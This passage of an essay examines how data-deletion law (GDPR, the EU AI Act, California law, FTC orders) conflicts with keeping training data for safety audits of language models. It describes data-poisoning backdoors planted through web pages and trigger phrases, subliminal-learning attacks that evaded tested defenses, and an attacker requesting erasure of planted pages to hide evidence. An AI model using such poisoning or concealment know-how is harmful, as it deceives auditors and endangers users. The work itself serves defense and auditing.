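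The cause of subliminal learning is in some dispute. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small add-on instead of the whole model. But Tang and colleagues also produced the effect by fine-tuning all of a small model's parameters.

An attacker could use a similar effect. Draganov and colleagues adapted the effect to ordinary questions and answers, and it then worked across several model families. None of the 11 defenses they tried on the data reliably stopped it, including a filter given a full description of the attack. This seriously undermines the idea that level 4 is always sufficient, because an auditor could read every document and find nothing wrong.

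An auditor who knows which model generated the data could test that model for strange preferences and check whether it shares an ancestor with the model under investigation. Tang and colleagues found that a teacher model's measured preference doesn't fully predict what it passes on, and that how its own training documents expressed the preference also matters. So the auditor may also need the provenance record of the teacher, which could belong to another company.

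The name and version of a generating model are not personal data in themselves. A developer can record them for each machine-written document and keep a list of them after erasing the text. For the Olmo team's rewritten Reddit threads, for example, the record would identify both the original thread and the model that rewrote it.

The text may still be useful for automated analysis. In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) pushed a teacher model in a chosen internal direction and found that the gradients computed on the data it wrote correlated with that direction. They suggest using this correlation to audit data, but doing so would require level 4.

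### Looking for R

Suppose a year after training, a user reports that the imaginary developer's model writes gibberish whenever a strange two-word phrase appears. An auditor can confirm this by typing the phrase, but finding the source is harder. Going by the 2025 experiment, R probably didn't cause this alone, so assume the attacker planted 250 pages, including R.

At level 1, the auditor learns how much of the training data came from the web, which doesn't help. Level 2 adds a very long list of sites and dates but gives the auditor no reason to pick out R's. Level 3 shows that R passed the filters and when it was used in training, but it shows the same for hundreds of millions of other pages. The hashes of 13-word runs described in the previous section don't help either, because the trigger is only two words long.

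With level 4, the auditor searches the text for the phrase and finds the planted pages, including R, as long as they contain it word for word. The auditor can then use the lower levels to check whether the pages appeared around the same time, which sites hosted them, and which of the developer's other models were trained on them.

Suppose the developer erased R before anyone was suspicious. If the other 249 pages are still there, the same search finds them and the investigation loses very little. It would lose much more if all the pages named the same person and one request covered them all, or if a settlement forced the developer to delete the whole collection. In the worst case, all 250 texts are gone and the auditor has only their level 2 and level 3 entries, if the law lets the developer keep those.

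Whether source records help depends on how the attacker got the pages into the dataset. If the attacker bought expired domains, the auditor can look for sites that changed owners between listing and download. Carlini and colleagues searched for attacks this way, combining ownership records with a check for changed images. One domain in the dataset from 2018 looked suspicious, but it belonged to a domain reseller who was showing advertisements.

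The same search would fail if the attacker had posted comments on other people's websites. Graf and colleagues estimate that comments planted across the web could end up in about 0.13% of the documents in a training set built from Common Crawl, roughly twice Wikipedia's share of a modern training set. The pages would have no common owner, and most of the text on each would be harmless. Crawl dates might show a cluster if the attacker posted everything in one week, but millions of ordinary pages would have the same dates.

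Contributor records are most useful for fine-tuning data, which developers often buy from contractors. If the suspicious behavior involves one kind of task and one contractor wrote most of the examples for that task, the auditor has a lead before reading any of them. For web pages, the developer may know a page's address but not who posted a comment on it. Contributor records also contain personal data, since they include contributors' names.

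Batch records show when the model read each document, and saved checkpoints show when the behavior began. In Anthropic's charts for the two largest model sizes, the gibberish started after the models had read roughly 100 to 125 poisoned documents. If the 250 pages were spread evenly through the billion documents, the auditor would learn only that nearly half of them were in the first 400 to 500 million. The timing is also hard to interpret, since *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) found that a model's sensitivity to poison changes during training. Batch records would narrow the search much more if the poison had arrived in one delivery and the model had read it all at once.

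Tracing methods tend to need more than these records. In federated learning, where many participants train one model together, researchers have tried to identify who sent the poison. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026) notes that these methods typically rely on stored training gradients, which developers of code completion models don't keep. There seems to be no published test of whether source and date records alone are enough to trace the poison in a language model.

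### Retraining instead of reading

An auditor who can't read a suspicious batch could train a new model without it and see whether the behavior disappears. In principle, this gives a clear answer. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, models trained without the poison never produced the attacker's command, even when the prompt contained the trigger.

But the constant-number rule makes the results easy to misread. Suppose the auditor divides the billion documents into ten batches, with the 250 planted pages spread evenly among them. Leaving out any one batch still leaves 225 planted pages, which is probably enough for the backdoor, so the auditor could wrongly conclude that none of the batches contains poisoned data. Training a separate model on each half of the data might not work either. Each half would contain 125 planted pages, about the number at which the behavior was only starting to appear,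 so both models could show no sign of the backdoor. Retraining works much better if the planted pages are all in one batch and the auditor already suspects that batch.

It also requires a full training run and the text of every document *outside* the suspicious batch. One run may not be enough, since results vary with the random starting point. Souly and colleagues trained three models for each configuration.

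If the developer has already erased the planted pages, the auditor can retrain the model on the remaining data. If the backdoor disappears, its cause was probably among the deleted documents. These include P and every other page that somebody asked the developer to erase, and the auditor can no longer test them in smaller groups. The auditor therefore can't tell which documents caused the backdoor, who planted them or whether anyone did so deliberately.

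If the suspicious text still exists, the auditor can test it with much less computation by mixing it with clean text and training a small model. Training computation grows roughly with the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so the 600-million-parameter models in the 2025 experiment needed about 470 times less than the 13-billion-parameter ones, and both learned the backdoor from 250 documents. But a small model might not learn more complicated behavior. Hu and colleagues' smallest model carried out the attacker's command on only 13.1% of prompts, compared with 92.7% for the largest.

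### Searching the model instead of the data

All this would matter less if auditors could find backdoors by examining the model, because developers could then erase training data without giving up this part of safety auditing. Several methods for doing this, published in 2026, are promising.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that uses the tendency of poisoned models to memorize the poison especially well. The scanner gets a model to repeat fragments of its training data and looks for strings that affect the model in unusual ways. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed response, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, an actual false alarm rate of 20% would still be compatible with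 that result.

If this worked on R, the auditor could recover part of R's text from the model after the developer had deleted R from the dataset. That would help the investigation but would be a problem for the person named in R, whose data might also still be in the model.

The scanner needs access to the model's weights and works best when the trigger always produces the same output. Microsoft recommends using it alongside other defenses. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea behind it on a less obvious backdoor, which responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts that the model produced without a prompt was related to the backdoor, but that text stood out when the researchers compared the model's internal activity with that of a second model.

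*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) presents a method that looks for traces of the trigger in the weights, without running the model, and ranks every token in the vocabulary. Part of the true trigger ranked first in all 14 ordinary backdoors, and in 10 of 12 cases where the attacker had retrained the relevant layers on clean data to hide the traces. These were small models with backdoors added during fine-tuning, so the results may not carry over to a large model that picked up R during pretraining.

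The test that most resembles an audit after deletion gave the least encouraging results. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They assumed an auditor who has the weights and knows what kind of behavior to look for, but has no training data. The best method tried about 24,000 possible triggers and ranked them by how often they produced the bad behavior. The real trigger came first in 14 of 28 cases, but only after the researchers had added it to the list. Three methods that had to construct the trigger never found it. They found other strings that got past the model's safeguards, and an auditor could easily mistake these strings for a backdoor.

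One of the backdoors, which had no trigger phrase, made the model negative whenever a certain famous person came up. To find it, an auditor would already have to suspect that it involved that person. Hughes and colleagues conclude that no method reliably finds every backdoor.

Interpretability research, which studies a model's internal activity, has been more successful at detecting when a backdoor is active. *LLM Forensics* (2026) separated prompts with a trigger from other prompts almost perfectly, although the researchers knew the triggers in advance. A monitor like this might protect users even if nobody finds R. Ordinary ability tests can't replace it, because they barely distinguish poisoned models from clean ones. After pretraining, Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general tests, and the clean one scored 58.3%.

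A negative result from any of these methods is therefore weak evidence that a model is clean. A positive result is much more useful, because the auditor can check a suspected trigger directly and the developer can try to train the response away. Neither step requires the original data. But if R is still on the web and nobody knows it was the source, the developer's next crawl may collect it again.

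## What deletion law requires developers to erase

The developer may hold data about the person named in P, the forum post about an illness, in three places. The stored dataset contains the post. Records derived from the dataset, such as a table of page addresses and labels, contain facts about the post. The trained model may have memorized part of it. Under the GDPR, the developer will usually have to delete P from the dataset, along with any derived data about it that is personal data. Regulators have mostly accepted less than deletion for the model.

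### The grounds for erasure

Article 17(1) of the GDPR gives people a right to erasure on six grounds. The EDPB's *2025 Coordinated Enforcement Action* (2026), a review of how organisations handle erasure requests, lists them. A person can demand erasure if:

1. the organisation no longer needs the data for its original purpose
2. the person withdraws their consent and the organisation has no other legal basis
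3. the person successfully objects to the use of the data, or objects to direct marketing
4. the organisation used the data unlawfully
5. EU or national law obliges the organisation to erase the data
6. the organisation collected the data from a child, with consent, while offering an online service.

Developers rarely rely on consent for scraped pages, because they have no practical way to ask everyone who appears on the web. The EDPB notes that private companies usually rely on "legitimate interest" instead. To do so, a company must have a lawful and specific interest and need the data to pursue it, and the interests of the people concerned must not outweigh its own.

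People can object to processing on this basis for reasons related to their own situation. The CNIL's examples are compromising photographs and remarks someone made online as a minor. The developer must then stop using the data unless it has compelling grounds to continue. The next section covers those grounds and the other exceptions to erasure.

Relying on legitimate interest also gives developers a reason to delete more than Article 17 requires. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) lists measures that can help a developer pass the balancing test. A developer could let people erase their data even if none of the six grounds applies, or wait between collecting data and training on it so that people have time to act. The draft guidelines on web scraping add an opt-out list, which people can use to identify themselves on particular sites and stop the developer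 from collecting their data there.

These measures are voluntary, but a developer that takes none of them may fail the balancing test. It would then have no legal basis for using the data, and people could demand erasure on the fourth ground. In the EDPB's example, an organisation that collects public voice recordings for a voice generator without any safeguards can't rely on legitimate interest.

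Developers must erase some personal data even if nobody asks them to. Under the principle of storage limitation, an organisation may keep personal data only for as long as its purpose requires. If the developer's only stated purpose was to train one model, it's hard to see why it would need P after training. It would have a better case if it also planned to train later models or had named safety audits as a purpose. The enforcement review describes an organisation that applied the longest retention period for any of its activities to all of them. A developer that kept the whole dataset for as long as its most demanding audit might need would make much the same mistake.

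### Health data and the cost of labeling it

P is also a special case because it contains health data, which Article 9 of the GDPR normally prohibits organisations from using. Jameson points out in *Mind the gap* that none of the exceptions fits model training neatly. The EU's Court of Justice has also ruled that if an organisation collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them, one sensitive item without an exception is enough to prohibit the use of the whole set. Applied literally to web pages, this would rule out most language models.

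The EDPB suggests that an earlier ruling about search engines might limit how the prohibition on processing sensitive data applies to developers. If they collected such data by accident and did what they could to keep it out, the prohibition might apply only within their "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". Among other things, they would have to delete the data immediately after collection or as soon as they identify it.

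If a classifier labels P as health-related for the developer's level 3 record, the developer has arguably identified it and should delete it before anybody complains. A developer who labels documents carefully for auditors may therefore have to delete more of them, which is a reason to label less carefully. But failing to check for sensitive data is also risky, because the same draft guidelines expect developers to filter for it.

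### When the developer can't identify the person

Most developers don't know who the people in their training data are. Under Article 11 of the GDPR, an organisation needn't keep or collect extra information to identify people just so that it can comply with the regulation. If it can't identify someone, that person's rights of access, correction and erasure don't apply unless they supply the information needed to identify them. As the CNIL explains, a developer who has blurred the faces in a set of photographs needn't keep the originals in case someone asks for their photograph to be deleted.

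Article 11 gives the developer little protection while the developer still has P's text, because the person can send the page's address, a username or a sentence from the post for the developer to search for. A username alone may not be enough, because other people could share it. Searching by address can also fail, because deduplication may have kept a copy from a different site. A sentence is the most reliable, and the developer could also find it using the passage fingerprints that auditors use to find leaked test questions.

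Article 19 also requires the developer to tell everyone who received the data that it has been erased, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. The CNIL recommends that developers log who downloads a shared dataset and use the licence to require them to pass on deletions. A developer therefore can't avoid erasure just by giving a copy of P to an outside body for safekeeping.

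### How much of a document has to go

Article 17 covers the requester's personal data, which may not be the whole document. Suppose R, the page an attacker planted, names a real person in one paragraph, and the rest is unrelated text containing the trigger phrase. The developer could delete that paragraph and keep the rest if what remains no longer relates to an identifiable person.

That condition is hard to meet if R is still online, because anyone can paste a sentence from the redacted copy into a search engine and find the original page with the name on it. A web search is among the most likely means of identification, so the redacted copy could still be personal data. The same problem affects a derived record that contains R's address but not its text.

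Many organisations try to anonymise data instead of deleting it, but not all of them succeed. In the enforcement review, 32 privacy authorities examined how organisations apply the right to erasure, and 764 organisations answered their questions. Several authorities found that organisations had only masked part of the data or replaced names with codes, which doesn't count as deletion. The EDPB also found that the technical quality of anonymisation had little to do with an organisation's size, since some mid-sized organisations used strong methods while some large ones used weak masking.

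The review is only indirect evidence about AI developers, because more than half of the answers came from public bodies and about 70% of the organisations received fewer than ten erasure requests a year. If organisations with so few requests struggle to anonymise data properly, a developer with a billion documents will probably find it at least as hard.

The right to erasure applies to labels and processing logs as it does to the text, if they relate to an identifiable person. The CNIL's advice on access requests supports this reading. It recommends giving people the annotations and metadata attached to their data along with the data itself, which suggests that it considers them part of that data.

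### Backups and slow deletions

A developer normally has several copies of its training set, including backups that are difficult to edit. Half of the authorities in the review raised concerns about backups. Many organisations had no procedure for erasing a person's data from backups and waited for newer backups to overwrite the old ones. One authority found it difficult to tell whether deleting data in stages over long periods met the GDPR's requirement to erase "without undue delay".

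The EDPB accepts that changing a backup isn't always advisable, since a backup is meant to preserve the data intact after an accident or attack. An organisation that leaves a backup unchanged should keep track of erasure requests and apply them as far as possible if it restores the backup. This means keeping some record of what to delete. The section on hashes covers the lists that developers can use for this.

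Some organisations replace deleted data in a backup with random characters, which the review counts as good practice. Doing the same with training data could help auditors. If a developer overwrites P with the same number of meaningless tokens, every other document keeps its place in the training order. An auditor could still work out what the model read at each step, although nobody could exactly repeat the step that contained P.

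The review also gives developers some time to avoid hasty deletions. An organisation normally has one month to respond to a request, and two more if requests are complicated or numerous. If it needs time to decide, it can restrict the data, which means storing it without otherwise using it. The developer would take P and R out of the training pipeline at once and delete them later. It might use this time to check each page for signs of poisoning, if the law allows that use of restricted data. But the developer is unlikely to recognize R a year before anyone knows the trigger.

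Routinely refusing requests would be riskier. More than a dozen authorities reported problems with how organisations use the exceptions to erasure, and some organisations applied them automatically instead of assessing each case. Most organisations refused either very few requests or more than half of them. But a high refusal rate isn't necessarily a sign of abuse, since the authorities that carried out enforcement actions found most of the refusals justified.

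### Is the model itself personal data?

An erasure request can apply to a trained model only if the model contains personal data. In its 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board rejected the idea that a trained model is always anonymous. A model's parameters may retain information about people in mathematical form, even though no parameter corresponds to a particular person.

A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood that someone could extract personal data about people in its training set is insignificant, and so is the likelihood of obtaining such data through ordinary questions, intentionally or not. Regulators assess this case by case from the developer's documentation, considering all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. Some models can never qualify, such as one fine-tuned to imitate a particular person's voice.

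If the model is anonymous, the GDPR doesn't apply to it, so the developer can erase P from the dataset and leave the model alone. Large language models may have trouble meeting the conditions for anonymity. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) has pointed to growing evidence that people can extract training data from models, and says this data may include email signatures and passwords (Poireault, 2026, *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push*).

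For models that do contain personal data, the CNIL recommends querying the model to see what it has memorized about the person. The developer should tell the person what it found, including examples of outputs. If the developer can neither find memorized data nor rule it out, it should say so. A developer that still has P can also confirm that it trained the model on P. Once P and its records are gone, the developer may be unable to tell even the person named in P which models it trained on the post.

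### Deleting the data and keeping the model

Retraining the model without the data to be erased is the most reliable way to remove that data's influence. The CNIL, France's data protection authority, wants developers to consider retraining whenever it wouldn't be disproportionate, especially when the data is sensitive or its disclosure would be harmful. Developers can handle deletion requests in batches by retraining periodically, then supply the new version to users and require them by contract to switch to it.

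The cost of retraining a model immediately would be hard to justify for a single post among a billion documents. According to the ICO's *Engineering individual rights into generative AI models*, developers and other industry respondents to a consultation mainly argued that retraining was impractical or technically infeasible. They wanted to handle erasure with output filters, which block answers that contain certain information. Civil society groups replied that if developers can't respect people's rights, their models are unlawful.

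A developer who doesn't retrain can still delete P from the stored dataset and add it to a list of material that its crawlers and filters must keep out of future training sets. It may also filter the current model's outputs. The current model keeps the same parameters until a new model, trained without P, replaces it.

The EDPB concedes that personal data "cannot be easily deleted from a model", and it comes close to accepting output controls instead of deletion for sensitive data that a developer collected by accident. It says that if such data appears in the model's output, the developer should immediately take steps to prevent this, for example with better filters or restrictions on certain prompts, and should consider unlearning in the longer term. However, according to A&O Shearman's *ICO publish outcome report on AI consultation series*, the ICO's view is that filtering a model's outputs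 doesn't delete anything from the model.

As a result, the model no longer matches the records an auditor checks. Suppose the developer deletes R and the attacker's other pages, and the auditor then searches the updated dataset for the trigger phrase. The search finds nothing, although the model still has the backdoor. A membership test on the updated dataset would also give the wrong answer, because the model trained on R but the dataset no longer contains it. Auditors need to know at least when the dataset changed after training and by how many documents, neither of which identifies anyone.

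Replacing the model doesn't always remove R's influence either. If the developer starts the next model from the old one's parameters, or has the old one write some of the new training data, the new model may inherit what the old one learned from R. The earlier experiments on subliminal learning suggest that what it inherits could be invisible in the text the old model wrote.

Deletion can also prevent retraining, the CNIL's preferred remedy, because retraining requires the rest of the training data. A developer who deletes the entire dataset after training, which may look like the most private option, can no longer produce the same model without P. It can only keep the existing model, try to unlearn P or start again with different data.

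### The state of unlearning

Unlearning would solve much of this problem if it worked reliably. The exact approach is to retrain without the deleted data. Approximate methods adjust the finished model until it stops producing the unwanted material, but the material may still be there. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang et al., 2024) tested methods designed to preserve a model's other abilities. On average, the models retained 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to have lost. Storing the parameters at lower precision, a common way to save memory, raised the figure to 83%. The CNIL says that researchers often report promising advances but that developers generally can't find the parameters that correspond to one person. The EDPB treats guaranteed unlearning as something technological progress might bring. Many methods also need the text that the model is supposed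 to forget, so a developer who wants to use one has to do so before deleting P. The section on commitments covers ways to prove that unlearning took place.

### When a regulator orders deletion

Regulators can demand much more than an individual can. If a developer trained a model on unlawfully processed data, regulators can order the developer to erase the affected part of the dataset. Where this isn't possible, the EDPB says they may order the developer to delete the whole dataset, the model or both. They can act without a request from anyone whose data is involved.

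Any such order has to be proportionate. A regulator may consider the risk to the people concerned, the seriousness of the violation, the amount of personal data, and whether the measure is technically and financially feasible. It may also consider less drastic remedies such as retraining. A regulator is therefore unlikely to order the destruction of a major model over one post like P. A developer who had knowingly collected millions of medical records would have a much weaker case against such an order.

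An order to delete the whole dataset would damage safety audits in a way that individual requests rarely do. The developer would lose Q and all 250 of the attacker's pages at once, and if the model was not deleted too, auditors would have nothing to compare it with.

Unlawful training can also affect companies that deploy a model they didn't train. The EDPB expects them to carry out an appropriate check of whether the developer used personal data unlawfully. The check should consider where the data came from and whether a regulator or court has found a violation. For this, the company needs some provenance information, probably at level 2. But if the developer made the model anonymous after training, the earlier violation should not affect the model's later use.

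### What the UK and Irish regulators asked for in late 2026

On 8 October 2026, the ICO announced that ten AI developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, had changed how they handle personal data or promised to. The ICO told developers to identify a lawful basis for training on personal data, explain clearly what they do with it, let people exercise their rights and show that their safeguards substantially reduce the risks.

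*ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026) reports that the ICO thinks developers will struggle to obey UK privacy law as long as they train models the way they do now. The ICO has raised this with the government. *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?* (Heaton, 2026) adds that the ICO accepts that removing someone's details from an already trained model remains an open problem. This is presumably why the ICO hasn't asked developers to use a particular method.

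Ireland's Data Protection Commission concentrated on keeping data from entering models. Its *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026), released on 4 December, says that several companies had planned to train on private messages that AI agents could read on users' behalf, but agreed not to after discussions with the regulator. Several also committed not to train on special category data, such as health information. The statement reminds people that they can opt out of training, but it does not set a method for removing data from an existing model.

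Prevention avoids the conflict between deletion and auditing, because auditors don't need records of messages that no model was trained on. But it comes too late for P and R.

### California's narrower right

The California Consumer Privacy Act also gives California residents a right to deletion, but a narrower one than the GDPR's. It applies to personal information that a business collected *from* the consumer. Someone who typed medical details into a chatbot could ask the company to delete the conversation, including a copy in a fine-tuning set. P came from a forum, so the right probably doesn't cover it. The law also excludes much publicly available information, such as facts that people have themselves made public without restricting the audience.

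The state's rules on backups are easier to follow than the EU's. A business may wait to delete data from an archive or backup until it restores that system or next uses it for a commercial purpose. An old copy of a training set could therefore remain in storage for years.

California has gone further than most jurisdictions on models. Under a 2024 amendment, personal information can exist in AI systems capable of outputting it. This seems to rule out the argument that a model can never contain personal information, but the amendment doesn't specify how a developer should delete that information from a model.

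The state's Delete Act of 2023 covers data brokers, companies that sell information about people with whom they have no direct relationship. It created a single website where a resident can ask every registered broker to delete their data. The law required brokers to start processing these requests in August 2026 and to check for new ones at least every 45 days. Brokers must also delete any data they later acquire about the same person, with some exceptions.

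A developer who only trains models on scraped pages probably isn't a data broker, but one who sells the underlying dataset might be. The Act can also affect a developer's suppliers. If a broker deletes a record after selling it to the developer, the developer may hold the only copy, and an auditor can no longer compare it with the original.

### Orders to destroy models

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has required companies to delete models as well as data. In 2021 it settled with Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app. The FTC alleged that the company had misled users about facial recognition and kept the photos of people who had deactivated their accounts. The settlement required Everalbum to delete those photos and any models or algorithms it had developed with its users' photos or videos.

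A 2022 settlement with WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, applied the same remedy to a weight-loss app that had collected children's data without proper parental consent. In 2023 the FTC settled with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid over its use of facial recognition to identify suspected shoplifters. The company had to delete the images it had collected and the models and algorithms derived from them.

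These FTC orders punished unlawful conduct, and an individual can't obtain one by filing a deletion request alone. They also concerned fairly specialised systems. Destroying a general-purpose language model would affect many more users and cost far more to reverse, so the precedents don't show that the FTC would order it.

Destroying the model ensures that no influence of the deleted data remains in use, but it would also take away the auditor's best evidence. If the imaginary developer had to destroy both its dataset and its model, nobody could investigate how R had caused the backdoor or whether other developers had collected the same pages.

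### Deleting pirated books after training

Copyright cases can lead to deletion too. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors sued Anthropic over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. In June 2025 the judge ruled that training a language model on books was fair use, but that downloading pirated copies to build a permanent library was not. The parties then agreed to settle for at least $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 works. The judge gave the settlement preliminary approval in September 2025.

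The settlement requires Anthropic to destroy the pirated files and any copies made from them, unless it has an existing duty to preserve them as evidence. It doesn't require Anthropic to destroy or retrain any model. The FTC has taken the opposite approach, but the settlement's terms make sense given the ruling, which faulted how the company got the books and not training as such.

If those books contained test questions or dangerous passages, auditors could no longer search the developer's own copies for them. However, the parties compiled a public list of the works covered by the settlement, and anyone can buy or borrow another copy of most published books. The list works much like a level 2 record, but it covers only part of the more than seven million pirated copies that the judge found Anthropic had downloaded, and it doesn't show which of the books any model trained on.

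A similar list would be less useful for web pages like R, which may have changed or disappeared since training.

### What happens to P and R

Under the GDPR, the person named in P can demand that the developer delete the post and any republished copies it can find. The developer should also delete or properly anonymize the label and the page address in its derived records. It would then check whether the model has memorized the post, block the post in outputs if necessary, and leave it out of the next training run. Retraining immediately would probably be disproportionate unless the model readily repeated the person's name and illness.

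R's case depends more on the details. R may contain no health data or other sensitive information about the person it names, so they would probably have to object on grounds relating to their own situation or rely on the developer's voluntary policy. The objection would be strong if the attacker made up something damaging about them. The developer could try to show compelling grounds for keeping R, but a year before anyone discovers the backdoor, it has no particular reason to refuse.

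The law may still let the developer keep the rest of R's text if it removes everything that could identify the person. An auditor could later find the two-word trigger phrase by searching that text. This would fail if the trigger included the person's name, or if a search engine could still connect the text to the original page. The developer would also have to redact the text for every request, because it can't tell which pages are planted.

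Few developers have much incentive to go to this trouble. Deleting the whole page is easier and legally safer, and losing one page in a billion has no noticeable effect on the next model. An attacker could exploit this by putting their own name on the planted pages and asking for erasure after training.

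## Legal grounds for keeping training data

Article 17(3) of the GDPR lets an organisation refuse an erasure request if it needs the personal data for one of five purposes. The EDPB lists them in its enforcement review:

1. freedom of expression and information
2. a legal obligation under EU or national law, or a task in the public interest or under official authority
3. public health
4. archiving in the public interest, scientific or historical research, or statistics
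5. establishing, exercising or defending legal claims.

Safety auditing isn't on the list, so a developer who wants to keep R for future auditors has to justify it under one of these purposes or show that the person never had a right to erasure. The other three purposes are more promising than freedom of expression, which mainly protects publishers such as newspapers, and public health, which is meant for work such as medical care and disease control.

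### The argument from a legal obligation

A legal duty to keep training data would help developers most, because it could cover every page in the set. The argument for such a duty goes like this:

1. The law requires safety audits.
2. Safety audits need the content of the training data.
3. Keeping the content is therefore necessary to comply with a legal obligation, so Article 17(3)(b) allows the developer to refuse erasure.

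A legal duty to audit justifies keeping the content of training data only if the required audits need that content. Some audits clearly do, such as a search for paraphrased test questions or a newly discovered trigger phrase. Whether the law requires those audits depends mainly on the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence.

The AI Act doesn't override the GDPR. Article 2(7), which the law firm Osborne Clarke reproduces in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), leaves data protection law in force, subject to two provisions on bias correction and supervised testing. That alone doesn't defeat the argument for keeping the data, since the GDPR's exception allows for duties in other laws, but the developer has to point to an actual duty.

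### High-risk systems

The Act's most detailed data rules cover high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council postponed these rules through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the sensitive areas listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to those in regulated products, such as medical devices. Systems on the market by the relevant date are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly.

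Article 10 requires developers of high-risk systems to train them on data that meets quality standards and to examine the data for bias. The consultancy TechGDPR argues in *AI Data Retention Strategy under the GDPR and the EU AI Act* that this implies keeping the data long enough to check it during development. That seems right, but it wouldn't justify keeping P or R for years afterwards.

Article 11 requires technical documentation. According to *Annex IV* (European Commission online edition), this includes a general description of the training data, its provenance, and how the developer selected, labeled and cleaned it. These are mostly level 1 records, with some level 2. The developer doesn't have to attach the data itself.

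The ten-year retention rule in Article 18 applies to documents. *Article 18* on artificialintelligenceact.eu lists the technical documentation, the quality management system documentation, two kinds of paperwork from outside certifiers, and the developer's declaration that the system complies. It doesn't mention data sets. TechGDPR also concludes that the ten years cover documentation and not raw personal data.

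The best evidence for a duty to keep content is in Article 74. Paragraph 12 gives national authorities "full access" to the training, validation and testing data of a high-risk system when they need it for their work (European Commission, *Article 74*). A developer could argue that this right would be worthless if companies could delete the data first. Paragraph 13 offers some support for this argument, because it allows authorities to see source code only after checks based on data and documentation have proved insufficient. *Market Surveillance and Control of AI Systems in the Union Market* (Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou, 2025) calls Article 74 a core article for effective enforcement.

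Article 74 is more naturally read as letting authorities see whatever data the developer still lawfully holds than as requiring the developer to keep it. The article sets no retention period. Legislators set a ten-year period for five kinds of document and could easily have added data sets to that list. It would be surprising if they had created an unlimited duty to store personal data that can only be inferred from a power of access.

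Article 15 is more relevant to R. It requires high-risk systems to have, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning. A developer investigating a suspected attack could reasonably argue that it needs to keep the suspicious pages to comply. Before anyone suspects an attack, the duty is too general to justify keeping a particular page about a particular person, let alone every such page.

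### General-purpose models

The imaginary developer's language model is a general-purpose model, a category with its own rules. The law firm Taylor Wessing gives 2 August 2025 as the deadline for complying with them. Developers of models already on the market by that date have until August 2027.

Article 53, as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 53 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, requires developers to write technical documentation that covers the training and testing process, keep it up to date, and provide it on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. *Annex XI*, as published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets the minimum contents, which depend on the model's size and risks. For training data, these include its type and provenance, the number of data points, and how the developer obtained and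 filtered it. The public summary of training content, which the next section covers, is also a description of the data.

The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary code that developers can follow to show compliance, adds a retention period. Developers who sign its transparency chapter agree to keep old versions of their documentation for ten years after releasing a model, but this commitment doesn't make the records more detailed.

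Article 55 is the closest the law comes to requiring a safety audit. Developers of the most capable models must evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must assess and reduce any "systemic risks". The premise that the law requires audits is therefore true for these models, but the required audits mainly test the model, and a developer can carry them out without P or R.

A developer might argue that tracing a backdoor is part of reducing systemic risk. That is a good argument for keeping data if somebody has found a serious backdoor, but a much weaker one for keeping every page in case one turns out to be poisoned. For each deletion request, the developer would have to show that no less intrusive record would be enough.

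The AI Office's powers don't fill this gap. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes them as escalating from requests for information to evaluations of the model. Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, the Office can ask for the required documentation and "any additional information" it needs to assess compliance. That phrase is broad enough to cover a list of crawled sites, and perhaps the text of particular pages. But the developer can supply only what it still has, and Article 91 doesn't specify what it must keep.

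The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the Office request access to the model for evaluations, through programming interfaces and other technical means, including source code. Unlike Article 74, it doesn't mention training data. This power has applied since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92*.

### When the AI Office orders a developer to keep data

The 2026 amendments added one power that can cover the content. Under the new Article 75a, the AI Office may order a company to retain "all data and documents" that it considers necessary to assess compliance with the Act, and can fine companies that disobey. A developer who received an order covering R would have a legal obligation under EU law to keep R, and could refuse to erase it for as long as the order required.

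The power covers only AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, with some exceptions, and systems that belong to very large online platforms or search engines. It would cover a chatbot from the company that trained the underlying model, but not the model on its own.

The data must also help show whether the company has complied with the AI Act. For instance, since 2 December 2026 the Act has banned AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent, if the developer has not taken adequate precautions. The European Parliament and Council name data cleaning as one possible precaution, so the AI Office could have a reason to preserve an image dataset and check what the developer removed. It is less clear which rule a chatbot breaks by writing gibberish in response to an unusual phrase.

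An order also has to arrive before the data is deleted, and the AI Office has no more reason than the developer to suspect R in the first year.

The table summarises the main duties and powers. Only the one in the last row can require a developer to keep the content of its training data after training.

| AI Act provision | Covers | Applies from | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 10 | High-risk systems | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Train on data that meets quality standards |
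| Article 11 | High-risk systems | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Describe the data and its provenance |
| Article 18 | High-risk systems | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Keep the documentation for ten years |
| Article 74(12) | High-risk systems | In practice, when the rules above apply | Give authorities access to the data sets |
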